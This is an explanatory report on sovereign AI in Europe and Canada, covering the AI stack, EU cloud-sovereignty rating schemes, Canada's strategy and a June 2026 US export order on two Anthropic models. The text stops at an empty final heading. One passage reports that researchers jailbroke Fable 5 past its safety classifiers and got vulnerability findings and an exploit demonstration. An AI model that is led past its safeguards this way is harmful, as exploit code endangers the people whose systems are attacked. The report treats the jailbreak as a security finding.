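# Sovereign AI in Europe and Canada: National and Regional Control of Advanced AI Models

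## The parts of a frontier AI system and who supplies them

Sovereign AI is artificial intelligence that a state or region can keep using, inspect and govern without the consent of a foreign government or company. Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Israel and the United Arab Emirates are among the countries trying to build it. Goldman (2026), in *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers*, calls these countries "middle powers", meaning states with substantial economic and technical strength other than the United States and China. They back domestic developers, pay for data centres and sign agreements with one another. They hope to match foreign frontier models, or at least to do without them. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Frontier models come almost exclusively from the United States and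 China, according to The Innovator's *Focus On AI*, and the strongest public ones are American.

An AI service relies on a model, chips, a data centre, a power supply, a cloud provider and several kinds of software. Engineers call these layers the AI stack. A government can own one layer and depend on a foreign company for the layer beneath it, so a claim that a system is sovereign means little unless it is clear which layers the claim covers.

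### One question to CANChat

Canada's federal government runs CANChat, a chatbot for its staff. *Ottawa signs deal to use Cohere’s tech for its internal AI assistant* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that Shared Services Canada, the federal IT department, built it and that some 11,500 employees in 20 departments had signed up by February 2026. A wider rollout was due to begin in July.

To have CANChat draft a memo in French, an official first picks a model. One option is Command A, made by the Toronto company Cohere. The department agreed to pay C$339,000 for a one-year licence to it, starting in November 2025. Hemmadi also lists a version of Meta's Llama, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5. CANChat passes the request to serving software in a data centre, which runs the text through the chosen model on specialised chips and sends back the draft.

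Joshua Turner, a manager at Shared Services Canada, says in a video on the Government of Canada's *CANChat* page that Canadians operate the system and that only Canadian law applies to it. CANChat runs on a larger federal platform, and the Government of Canada's *GC AI Platform* page says the country no longer depends on foreign companies or governments for key AI technologies. In the video on that page, David Frost, a director in the same department, says only that Canada is no longer "wholly dependent" on them. Frost's narrower claim is accurate, because Canada still depends on foreign hardware.

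### Chips, electricity and data centres

Cohere says that Command A runs on two Nvidia chips. That small number makes the model attractive to customers that want to keep everything on their own machines. But Nvidia is an American company, and its chips provide most of the world's AI compute (the calculating capacity used to train and run models), according to the research group Epoch AI. Google is the main exception. It held more compute than any other owner at the end of 2025, a lead Epoch AI attributes to the chips Google designs for itself.

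Neither company manufactures its designs. TSMC, in Taiwan, has the vast majority of the world's capacity to make the most advanced processors and controls essentially all capacity for the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. The memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Epoch AI identifies processors, packaging and memory as the three main bottlenecks in AI chip production, all in short supply since 2023.

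Europe is strongest early in the supply chain, in the equipment used to make chips. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon. *Europe's AI Value Chain Position* (The Science Talk, 2026) summarises a Technopolis Group study for the European Commission, which put Europe's 2023 share of the most advanced lithography at 80 to 90 percent, against less than 2 percent of AI chip design and less than 5 percent of chip manufacturing. This gives Europe bargaining power but not much of the profit. The Brussels think tank Bruegel argues that the value in the stack goes overwhelmingly to whoever controls chip design and the software platform. European developers buy the same hardware as everyone else. The Next Web (2026) reports that Mistral, the leading French developer, has 13,800 Nvidia chips in its data centre near Paris.

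A chip supplier can withhold new chips, replacement parts and software updates. Its government can force it to do so through an export control, a law that restricts the supply of a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Chips already installed keep working, so the buyer would first notice that it could not expand and, some years later, that its machines were wearing out.

The world's AI chips together need more than 10 gigawatts of electricity, roughly twice what New York City consumes, according to an Epoch AI estimate in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Data centres draw this power from local grids under rules that the host state sets, so delays are more likely than a foreign cut-off. A report covered by Euronews (2026) lists slow grid connections and complex permits among the reasons Europe remains dependent on others. The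 same report found that the EU gets more than half of its data-centre hardware from five Asian countries.

Foreign companies often own the data centres even where the power is local. Mobile Europe's *European cloud providers tread water in growing market* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had more than 140 very large data centres operating in Europe in 2025. An owner can refuse space to a customer, or give it to someone who pays more.

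### The cloud

Most organisations rent AI chips, storage and networking from a cloud provider rather than buying chips and running them in their own data centres. The largest providers are known as hyperscalers, and their share of AI hardware is growing. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

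The general cloud market is similar. European providers' share of their home market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has stayed there, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). Their revenue in that market more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 70 percent of it, while the two largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, had 2 percent each.

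A cloud provider can cut off a customer faster than a chip maker can, because it can close an account in an afternoon. The report that Euronews covered calls this power an American "kill switch". Hosting systems domestically does not by itself remove it. The Government of Canada's *GC AI* page promises models on the systems of government-approved cloud providers, but an American company can own a data centre in Ontario, and Ottawa's approval does not change who has administrator access.

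### Training a model and running it

A model starts as a very large set of random numbers. In training, a cluster of chips runs text through the model, measures how far the model's prediction of the next token (a fragment of text) was from the actual one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The cluster repeats this over trillions of tokens. The final numbers are the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model.

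Running a model, which engineers call inference, does not change its weights. The chips use the weights to compute one token from the user's text, add that token to the text, and repeat.

Training and inference need hardware in different ways. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6*N* arithmetic operations per token, where *N* is the number of weights in use, and generating a token takes about 2*N*. Training a model on ten trillion tokens therefore takes about as much calculation as generating thirty trillion. Training also needs thousands of chips working in sync, usually for weeks or months, before the model can be used. Inference can start on a handful of chips and grow with demand.

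Mistral released Mistral Large 3 in December 2025. The model has 675 billion weights and uses 41 billion of them for each token, and Mistral trained it on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, according to Particle.news' *Mistral 3 Launches With Open-Weight Frontier Model and Edge Suite*. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 675 gigabytes, which just fits in the combined memory of five H200s at 141 gigabytes each. The smallest models in the same family run on a single chip with 4 gigabytes of memory.

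Five chips are too few to serve a whole civil service. The Innovator notes that Europe needs large computing capacity even to use frontier models at scale, let alone to develop them. But a state can build up that capacity in steps, and it can switch from one developer's model to another's from year to year.

### Closed and open weights

After training a model, a developer can keep the weights private or publish them. Gemini and GPT-5 are closed models, meaning their weights are private, so customers send text to a service run by Google, OpenAI or a cloud partner and get text back. The supplier can end access, raise the price, retire the version that a department has tested, or change the model's behaviour in ways the customer cannot check.

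An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Customers can examine it, adapt it and run it on their own machines, sometimes with no internet connection, which Goldman describes as a key part of Mistral's appeal to wary governments. A laboratory can run any test on the weights and measure the model's internal activity, but it cannot tell from hundreds of billions of numbers what text the developer trained on. Goldman notes a related worry among users outside China, that Chinese open-weight models' answers on history and politics may favour Beijing's views.

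Once a model's weights are public, its developer no longer decides who serves it. In August 2026, Mistral AI announced in *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* that it would host GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on the same infrastructure as its own models.

Control over a model also depends on its licence. Mistral published its Mistral 3 family under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use and modify the models, including commercially, with no end date. Cohere released Command A's weights in 2025 for non-commercial use only, and sells licences for commercial use. Shared Services Canada's licence from Cohere covers one running copy, or "instance", on government-approved machines in Canada for a flat fee. Cohere cannot switch that copy off remotely, as OpenAI could close an account, but it can decline to renew the contract.

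If the US government ordered American companies to stop serving the Canadian government, CANChat would lose Gemini and GPT-5 the same day. Command A and Llama would keep working, but only if they ran on machines that no American cloud company owned. Llama comes from Meta, which is also American, but Meta has published the model's weights, so a copy can run without Meta's servers.

### Adjustment, serving and application

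Developers and customers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little further on a narrower set of examples, such as legal drafting or a company's own manuals. Fine-tuning costs a small fraction of the original training. The version of Llama in CANChat is fine-tuned, and Shared Services Canada recommends it for professional correspondence. Mistral sells custom models that it trains on a client's own knowledge. A customer that holds the weights can do this work itself or hire anyone to do it. With a closed model, the developer decides which adjustments to offer and usually keeps the adjusted model on its own servers, so a customer that leaves loses the fine-tuning too.

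Serving software loads the weights onto the chips, queues requests and returns answers. It also ties a model to particular hardware. NVIDIA advertises the Mistral 3 family as optimised for NVIDIA platforms, and moving to another maker's chips takes engineering work and often makes answers slower at first. A developer that also serves its model can withhold capacity when demand peaks. Mistral now sells a service level that guarantees capacity, and lets customers choose whether processing happens in Europe or the United States. The European option still allows limited transfers to subcontractors elsewhere.

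The application is what the user sees. Canada built this layer itself, and it is probably the cheapest layer to replace. Owning it is worth less than it may appear. Tech Policy Press describes European application companies such as Lovable as a distribution channel for American models, because the brand and customers are European but part of each payment goes to the model supplier. An application company can control its users' access only while its model supplier keeps serving it. Gineikyte-Kanclere, Eggert and Skiotyte (2025), in *European Software and Cyber Dependencies*, a study for the European Parliament, found that American firms dominate every major layer of software.

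### Why the weights do not yield the next model

If a government has a good set of weights on its own machines, no supplier can take that model away, and it will work as well in five years as it does today. But by then it may be far behind the models other countries use, and it will contain no information about events after its training.

Whoever holds a model's weights can improve the model up to a point. Further training adds recent facts and new skills, and better software around the model improves its results. But building a successor requires the training text, the code that prepared it, the records of failed attempts, and the people who know why those attempts failed, none of which come with the weights.

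A frontier AI system also needs compute. In January 2026 the world had the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip used as a unit of measure. The 3,000 chips behind Mistral Large 3 are about 0.02 percent of that total. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, with capital spending across the industry approaching $1 trillion a year. A state that wants a new frontier model has to compete for compute again with each generation.

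It can instead wait for someone else to publish better weights. This has worked so far, but it depends on foreign developers, who decide with each release whether to publish. A developer that published its last model may sell the next one only as a service.

### Four companies

Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang, all former University of Toronto students, founded Cohere in Toronto in 2019, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T partnership with Cohere sets the stage*. Gomez had earlier co-written the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Cohere sells models and an office assistant called North to businesses and governments. In October 2026, Canada committed to invest up to C$1.6 billion in equity in the company, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*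 (2026).

Germany once hoped that Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company, would rival OpenAI. It has since given up large general models for specialised business applications, according to a news report carried by Infinity Compliance, and it helps companies and public agencies use these applications. In September 2026 it signed an agreement to merge with Cohere under Cohere's name, subject to regulators' approval (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*).

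Schwarz Group is the German retailer that owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland. Its technology arm, Schwarz Digits, runs a cloud service called STACKIT. The merged company's sovereign offering is to run on STACKIT, according to Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026). Schwarz Group was already an investor in Aleph Alpha and has committed €500 million in financing to Cohere.

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. It develops open-weight and closed models and a chatbot, Le Chat, and has begun to build its own data centres. According to its law firm, Orrick (2026), Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of €21 billion in September 2026, in a round led by the South Korean chip maker Samsung Electronics.

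## What governments mean by sovereign AI

A government that promises sovereign AI may mean that citizens' data will stay in the country (location), that no foreign court can demand it (law), that a domestic company will own the service (ownership), that domestic engineers can keep it running (operation), or that the country can build such systems itself (capability). Official documents often mix these promises. They are easier to judge separately, because a system can meet one requirement and fail the others.

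### Five tests

Location is the easiest requirement to check. A system passes if its data and machines are inside the country, or inside the EU where the EU sets the rule. Local courts and inspectors can then reach the machines, and no foreign state can seize them. But anyone with administrator access can control the machines from anywhere, so an engineer in Seattle can shut down a server in Frankfurt about as easily as one in Oregon.

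A system passes the law test if no foreign government or court can order its operator to hand over data or stop the service. Being based at home is not enough to pass, because some foreign laws apply to companies' operations abroad. The usual example is the US CLOUD Act, which covers data that American providers hold in other countries. An operator beyond the reach of foreign law can withhold customer data from foreign governments and ignore their sanctions. It can still go bankrupt, double its prices or drop a product, and its suppliers may still be subject to foreign laws.

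Governments also look at who owns and controls the company, because an owner can give it orders without going to court. A minority investor with a veto over strategy has some control, and a lender the company depends on may too. Domestic control prevents a foreign parent from closing the service or moving it abroad, but the company can still depend on foreign suppliers. If a European-owned provider resells American software, for example, its customers still depend on that software. If the provider also has a subsidiary in the United States, American courts have jurisdiction over that subsidiary.

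A system passes the operation test if people in the country could keep running it, repair it and patch its security holes even if every foreign supplier suddenly stopped work. That takes administrator access, documentation, the source code or the model's weights, and staff who have done the job before. Passing the test gains a country time, though its hardware will still wear out. Without this ability, its unpatched software may become unsafe within weeks.

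A country passes the capability test if its own companies or laboratories could build a replacement for the AI systems it uses. Canada and France pass for models, though not at the frontier, and neither passes for advanced chips. Domestic capability gives a government more bargaining power with foreign suppliers, who know that it could manage without them. It does not protect the systems now in use, since ministries may prefer a foreign model to the domestic one. A country can also lose this capability if a developer's staff or headquarters move abroad.

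### Canada's national strategy

Canada published *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026) in June 2026. Two of its six pillars come under the heading of sovereignty, one covering domestic compute, data and talent and the other covering Canadian AI companies. *Canada's AI Supposed Strategy* (Excess Copyright, 2026), a Canadian blog post published on 4 June after a quick look at the document, objects that it has no technical or legal definition of "sovereign". The closest the strategy comes to a definition is the government's aim that AI should rest on infrastructure over which Canadians have "a meaningful degree of sovereign control".

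The government does not say what kind of control it means or what degree of it would be meaningful. In a single paragraph on the country's weaknesses, it says that Canadian companies store sensitive data abroad (location), that foreign laws can govern that data (law), that federal operations rely on infrastructure Canada does not own (ownership), and that foreign employers keep recruiting the country's best AI researchers (capability). These problems have different remedies, since a data centre in Quebec would fix the first but might do nothing for the other three.

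The strategy's strictest requirement is that infrastructure run "under Canadian control and Canadian law" and not depend on platforms that a foreign government could restrict or withdraw. The government still welcomes investment from American hyperscalers, although a literal reading would exclude them, and arguably Nvidia's chips too, since Washington can restrict their export. It cites an estimate that Canada's commercial users will need 5.5 gigawatts of AI compute by 2030, and it expects hyperscalers to supply much of it. The sovereign data-centre partnerships it was finalising in June had proposed 850 megawatts by 2030, about 15 percent of the estimate. In practice, the requirement applies to a reserved part of the country's infrastructure, and the chapter does not specify which users must run their systems there.

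The Canadian government calls its general approach "build-partner-buy". Canada will build key capabilities at home whenever possible, and otherwise share them with trusted allies or buy what the market offers. Sharing with an ally spreads the risk, but Canada would still need a foreign government's consent, so a shared system falls short of full sovereignty.

The strategy is more definite about capability. The government warns that foreign models give other countries leverage, especially in public services and defence. It classes Canada's own foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks) as strategic assets and promises to keep them anchored in Canada. By its own figure, nearly 70 percent of Canadian-led start-ups end up headquartered abroad, so it wants to take equity stakes in leading technology companies, as it later agreed to do with Cohere.

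### The Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework

The European Commission needed a more exact definition of sovereignty for a tender to supply cloud services to EU institutions, so it wrote the *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (European Commission, 2025) in October 2025. Officials assess each bid against eight objectives, which carry different weights in the final score.

| Objective | Weight | What officials examine | Closest test |
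|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 15% | Who has decisive authority, protection against takeover, sources of finance | Ownership |
| Legal and jurisdictional | 10% | Exposure to foreign laws, channels through which foreign authorities could compel access | Law |
| Data and AI | 10% | Who holds the encryption keys, where processing happens, who trains and governs the AI models | Location, capability |
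| Operational | 15% | Whether EU staff can run and support the service without a foreign vendor | Operation |
| Supply chain | 20% | Where hardware and software come from, audit rights over suppliers | Capability |
| Technology | 15% | Open standards and licences, European independence in processors | Operation, capability |
| Security and compliance | 10% | Security teams under EU jurisdiction, patching without foreign vendors | Operation |
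| Environmental sustainability | 5% | Energy efficiency, recycling, emissions | None |

For each objective, a bid receives a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level, or SEAL, from 0 to 4. At SEAL-0, foreign parties have exclusive control under foreign law. At SEAL-1, they still have exclusive control, but EU law formally applies, though it is hard to enforce. At SEAL-2, EU law is enforceable, but material foreign dependencies and indirect foreign control remain. At SEAL-3, foreign control is marginal. SEAL-4, "Full Digital Sovereignty", means complete EU control with no critical foreign dependency.

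The buyer sets a minimum level for each objective and rejects any bid that misses one. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, published after the tender, defines a bid's overall level as its lowest level on any objective. So, at least at this stage, a provider's excellent security cannot make up for its having an American parent company.

It can do so at the next. Officials give each surviving bid a Sovereignty Score, which forms part of its mark for quality:

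Sovereignty Score = Σ (*s*ₙ ÷ *m*ₙ) × *w*ₙ, summed over the eight objectives

Here *s*ₙ is the points the bid earned on objective *n*, *m*ₙ is the maximum available, and *w*ₙ is the objective's weight in the table. In an invented example, Bidder A has a foreign parent and earns 50 percent of the points on the strategic objective, 40 percent on the legal one and 90 percent on the other six, which together carry 75 percent of the weight. Its score is 7.5 + 4 + 67.5 = 79. Bidder B, a smaller company under full European control, earns 75 percent on every objective and scores 75. If both meet the minimum level, the foreign-controlled bidder ranks as more sovereign.

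PPC Land's *EU's cloud sovereignty plan gives more points to efficiency than independence* makes a stronger version of this objection, arguing that a SEAL-2 provider could beat a SEAL-4 one. The Commission stresses in its guidance that the level takes precedence over the score, so a buyer that cares most about foreign control can set the minimum at SEAL-3 and exclude Bidder A before scoring. But the Commission set the minimum at SEAL-2 in its own tender, so the problem PPC Land describes could have arisen there. The Commission said it gave law a low weight because other parts of the tender already contained legal safeguards.

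IAPP's *EU debuts new digital sovereignty assessment tools* reports that the €180 million contract went to four European providers: Post Telecom, Proximus, Scaleway and STACKIT, the Schwarz Group cloud. After questions about how it had applied its criteria, the European Commission released the guidance and an explainer. The guidance has 43 questions, 19 of which bidders answer separately for every technical layer. The explainer, *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026), puts the number of criteria at 48.

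In the guidance's list of lessons, the Commission concedes that SEAL-4, the top level of the scale, is "not today relevant" because Europe depends on others for chips and other hardware. It suggests relaxing the level, at least for a time, because if no provider can reach it, the scale cannot separate a provider that is open to a hostile takeover from one that is not. But a relaxed SEAL-4 would certify "full" sovereignty over hardware that Europe cannot make.

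### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, would write a similar scale into law, with four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services sold to the public sector. Public bodies would need at least level 1 for all the cloud services they buy. Member states would have one year from the Act's entry into force to identify the public activities that matter to public order, in fields such as defence, justice and border control, and assign each of them level 2, 3 or 4. They would repeat this every two years. Authorities that had to change provider as a result would have at most 12 months to do so. Authorities could depart from the levels if no suitable recognised service existed, if a similar tender in the previous year had failed, or if the cost would be disproportionate.

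The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) sets out the criteria. Level 1 mainly concerns location. The provider must have an establishment in the EU and keep its infrastructure and customer data there, but the provider may be foreign-owned. At level 2, a foreign-controlled provider must also show that its owner cannot read customer data, disrupt or degrade the service, or make the provider enforce foreign sanctions that EU or national law does not recognise.

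Level 3 adds a rule on control. Neither the provider nor any subcontractor involved in the service may be controlled by a third country (in EU usage, any country outside the Union) or by a legal entity established in one. Their staff must be EU citizens. Level 4 keeps the rule on control and extends it to software, so no foreign entity may have effective control over the design, development, maintenance or evolution of the components.

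Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) summarises level 3 as requiring the provider to be "owned and controlled in the EU". The annex refers only to control, so a foreign shareholder does not necessarily disqualify a company. The Act takes its definition of control from a 2021 EU regulation on defence funding. Under the annexes, auditors should trace shareholders up to the ultimate owners and examine how the company appoints its board, which majorities its strategic decisions need and whether anyone can veto them. They should also look for influence through commercial or financial ties. William Fry's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* concludes that a provider's level will depend less on its engineering than on its corporate structure and home jurisdiction.

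The control rule has one exception at level 3 and none at level 4. Under the exception, the Commission could recognise a foreign country whose companies may apply, provided they meet safeguards like those at level 2. (The annex cites Article 19 for this power, but it is in Article 18.) The country would need an EU decision that its data protection is adequate. It would also have to give EU cloud companies equivalent access to its public contracts, and have no legal power to force a provider to degrade its service or apply sanctions that European law does not recognise. Cohere's eligibility might depend on whether the Commission recognises Canada.

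The Act's criteria do not cover hardware, so a provider can use any chips. Despite the Act's title, its levels grade cloud services, not AI models. The criteria mention AI mainly to stop foreign AI systems from training on public bodies' data. For AI systems, the Commission proposes a milder preference. In tenders for innovative cloud and AI products, public buyers would give points for a bidder's contribution to European industry. The Commission suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120, and the criterion must not decide the contract.

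The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* file lists it under the ordinary legislative procedure, which requires both Parliament and the Council of member states to agree to the text. Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) gave late 2027 as the target for adoption and described the core of the framework as highly likely to pass. The rules would apply a year after entry into force, so public buyers would probably not have to follow them before the end of 2028.

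### Degrees of sovereignty and managed dependence

Both EU schemes treat sovereignty as a matter of degree. In the recitals to the Act, the Commission refers to the "nuanced and layered nature of sovereignty" and expects that most public services will not need the highest levels. This makes economic sense, because it would be wasteful for a town library to pay for cloud services with the precautions an army needs.

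The Commission also describes the purpose of levels 1 to 3 as being able to act alone where necessary while staying engaged with international partners. *Balancing sovereignty and innovation*, by the law firm CMS, similarly describes the task as building domestic capacity while "managing strategic interdependency", and argues that Europe need not choose between sovereignty and openness.

The five tests measure the degree to which a country could carry on if a supplier left, but they do not measure interdependence. A country can also protect itself by making sure that its suppliers need something from it in return and so do not want to leave. Europe has some leverage of this kind through the Dutch company ASML's chip-making machines. A country with such leverage might fail the capability test for AI chips and still be fairly safe from a cut-off, but only as long as the other side believed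 the threat of retaliation and wanted to avoid the harm. For services that cannot tolerate an interruption, the ability to carry on alone matters more than leverage, because a Dutch export ban would not immediately help a hospital that had lost its cloud provider.

### Three systems compared

The table below shows how the tests differ by applying them to three systems, all in an EU country. It assumes that the national supercomputer offers its model as a cloud service. The last two rows are estimates from the published criteria, not official ratings.

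| | US closed model in a US-owned data centre | Mistral model on a European-owned cloud with Nvidia chips | Chinese open-weight model on a national supercomputer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Law | Fail: US law reaches the developer and the operator | Pass for the service, but US export controls reach new chips | Pass for the service, but foreign export controls may reach new chips |
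| Ownership | Fail | Pass, unless a foreign investor can direct or block strategy | Pass: the state owns the machine, and the developer has no part in running it |
| Operation | Fail: the customer has neither the weights nor administrator access | Mostly pass, if the operator holds the weights | Mostly pass |
| Capability | Fail | Partial: Europe can train a successor but cannot make the chips | Fail for the model: the country can adapt it but not replace it |
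| Likely SEAL | 1 | 2 or 3 | 2 |
| Likely level under the Act | 1, perhaps 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 3 |

The American system meets only the location requirement. That helps somewhat with data protection, but it would not help a ministry whose account the supplier had closed.

The Chinese model does far better on the five tests because its developer gave up control by publishing the weights. The tests concern only control, however, and a government can have full control of a model that is still untrustworthy. They would not detect the political slant that some users suspect in Chinese models, so a government that chose this system would have to test the model's behaviour separately.

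The two EU schemes would probably treat the Chinese model differently. The Cloud Sovereignty Framework calls for EU-designed AI at SEAL-3 on the data and AI objective, so a service using a Chinese model could reach only SEAL-2 on that objective, and therefore overall. The annexes to the Act contain no criterion on who trained a model. At level 3, a foreign software component is acceptable if the provider blocks any remote features that could disrupt the service, submits security-relevant parts to source-code audits and has a plan for replacing them. It is unclear how an auditor would apply the source-code audit requirement to model weights, which are not source code.

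Mistral's rating depends on how its chips are treated. According to the Commission's guidance, a service at SEAL-3 on the legal objective leaves member states with no exposure to export controls. A strict assessor could lower Mistral's service to SEAL-2 because it relies on American chips, while a lenient one would consider only the cloud company and the model. The Act excludes hardware, so the chips themselves do not count, but Nvidia's chips need Nvidia's driver software, which is in scope. Level 4 bars foreign companies from controlling how a component develops, so the driver would probably disqualify a service at that level.

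### Sovereignty as a sales label

Sceptics object that "sovereign" has become a marketing term. Within weeks of the Commission's framework, the cloud provider Safespring scored itself in *The EU just defined Sovereign Cloud, here is our score* (Safespring, 2025). It gave itself a 4 for environmental sustainability, citing green electricity and the reuse of waste heat. The mark may be fair, but it is self-awarded, and the category has little to do with foreign control. The Commission is harsher in the recitals to its Act, where it writes that cloud companies have answered Europe's worries with tailored services that don't solve the core problems of foreign law's reach and the risk of disruption. Governments also use the word loosely, as Canada did when it claimed to have ended its dependence on foreign AI suppliers.

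Defenders of the term reply that graded tests can make it more precise. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, told Agence Europe that providers will be able to demonstrate their level "on the basis of clear criteria" (*European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*). A buyer could then ask for a service's level and the evidence for it, instead of asking whether the service is sovereign. Eurosmart's *Position Paper on the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026) supports the approach but warns that the scheme's credibility depends on the integrity of its levels. The industry association wants regular reassessment because a company's owners, suppliers and political surroundings can change after it is rated.

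The draft Act already partly provides for this at levels 2 to 4. Independent auditors would examine the provider and review their findings every year, and the provider would have to report any change that might affect its rating. National authorities could impose fines, and withdrawn ratings would stay on a public register for five years. Providers would choose and pay their own auditors, which is a familiar weakness, though the fee could not depend on the result.

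Checks are much weaker at level 1, the minimum for the whole public sector. The provider assesses itself and issues its own statement of conformity. If the provider is a small or medium-sized company, every member state must accept the statement without a prior check by any authority. In its own tender for a €180 million contract, the Commission found that checking bidders' declarations took significant effort. A contract of that size justified the effort, but a small town's purchase of an AI office assistant will not. Canadian buyers lack even a self-assessed level to consult, because the national strategy's chapters on sovereign infrastructure and domestic companies set no levels.

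## Why governments want models under their own control

The strongest reason governments give for wanting their own models is that a foreign supplier, or its government, can cut off a country's access to a model it relies on. This risk was hypothetical for close US allies until June 2026, when the US government restricted two models made by Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops Claude. Other reasons involve money and jobs, national languages, the armed forces, bargaining power and foreign access to data. Some of these reasons justify a frontier model, while others justify only a reliable one, which is much cheaper.

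### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block potentially harmful cybersecurity requests.

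Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way round these safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The US government learned of their report, and on 12 June Anthropic received a letter telling it to suspend all access to both models by "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter did not give specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it (Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)).

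The letter was an export control. *Export Controls on Software, Transfers in the Cloud, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Canadian law firm Cassels, describes it as a licensing requirement for all destinations and "all foreign persons". US export rules also apply inside the country, because they treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export, called a deemed export. The American law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the US government had used export controls on a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

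The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company switched both models off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A billing address would not have been enough, since a company in Ohio may employ French engineers. Many requests also come from software rather than directly from a person. Greenberg Traurig notes that companies build models into internal tools and automated workflows, and that a foreign employee who used such a tool could put their employer in breach.

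The software developer Simon Willison (2026) timed the loss of access with a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model responded at 9:57 pm but was unavailable at 9:59 pm, four hours 38 minutes after the letter arrived. The error message suggested using Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable Anthropic model, which the order did not cover.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the jailbreak was dangerous. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that many, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. A senior administration official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Others suspected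 a political motive, because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. Foreign customers had no part in the disagreement and could not have prevented it.

### ENISA and Canada

Some of the roughly 200 organisations with access to Mythos Preview, an earlier version of the model, kept it after the shutdown, according to a Bloomberg story cited in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). The two companies that confirmed they still had access, Cisco and the industrial-security firm Dragos, are both American.

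ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, did not yet have access when the order arrived, although Constantin's article also lists it among those cut off. Anthropic had offered it a place in Glasswing after meeting Commission officials in San Francisco on 29 May. An ENISA official said in early June that the agency did not yet have active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, and the EU first had to set up a secure way of using the model. The two sides were still negotiating terms (Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*) when the order arrived. They did not cancel a meeting planned for 18 June, although Anthropic by then legally needed a licence to provide the access it had offered (The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud*).

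ENISA had access to Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). It is hard to say how much of that delay Washington caused, because the order lasted less than three weeks and ENISA would have needed time to agree on security arrangements anyway.

Canada was further along. On 2 June, Evan Solomon, the federal minister for AI, confirmed that the government had access to Mythos Preview through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the country's signals intelligence agency. He said it would help protect government services and critical infrastructure (BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*). The order came ten days later and named Mythos 5, not the preview, so Canada may have kept its access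 to the preview. But on 2 July, Riehl (2026) was still asking Anthropic and the Centre whether Canadian organisations had Mythos again (*Canadians can once again access Anthropic’s Fable after US lifts ban*).

### How the order ended

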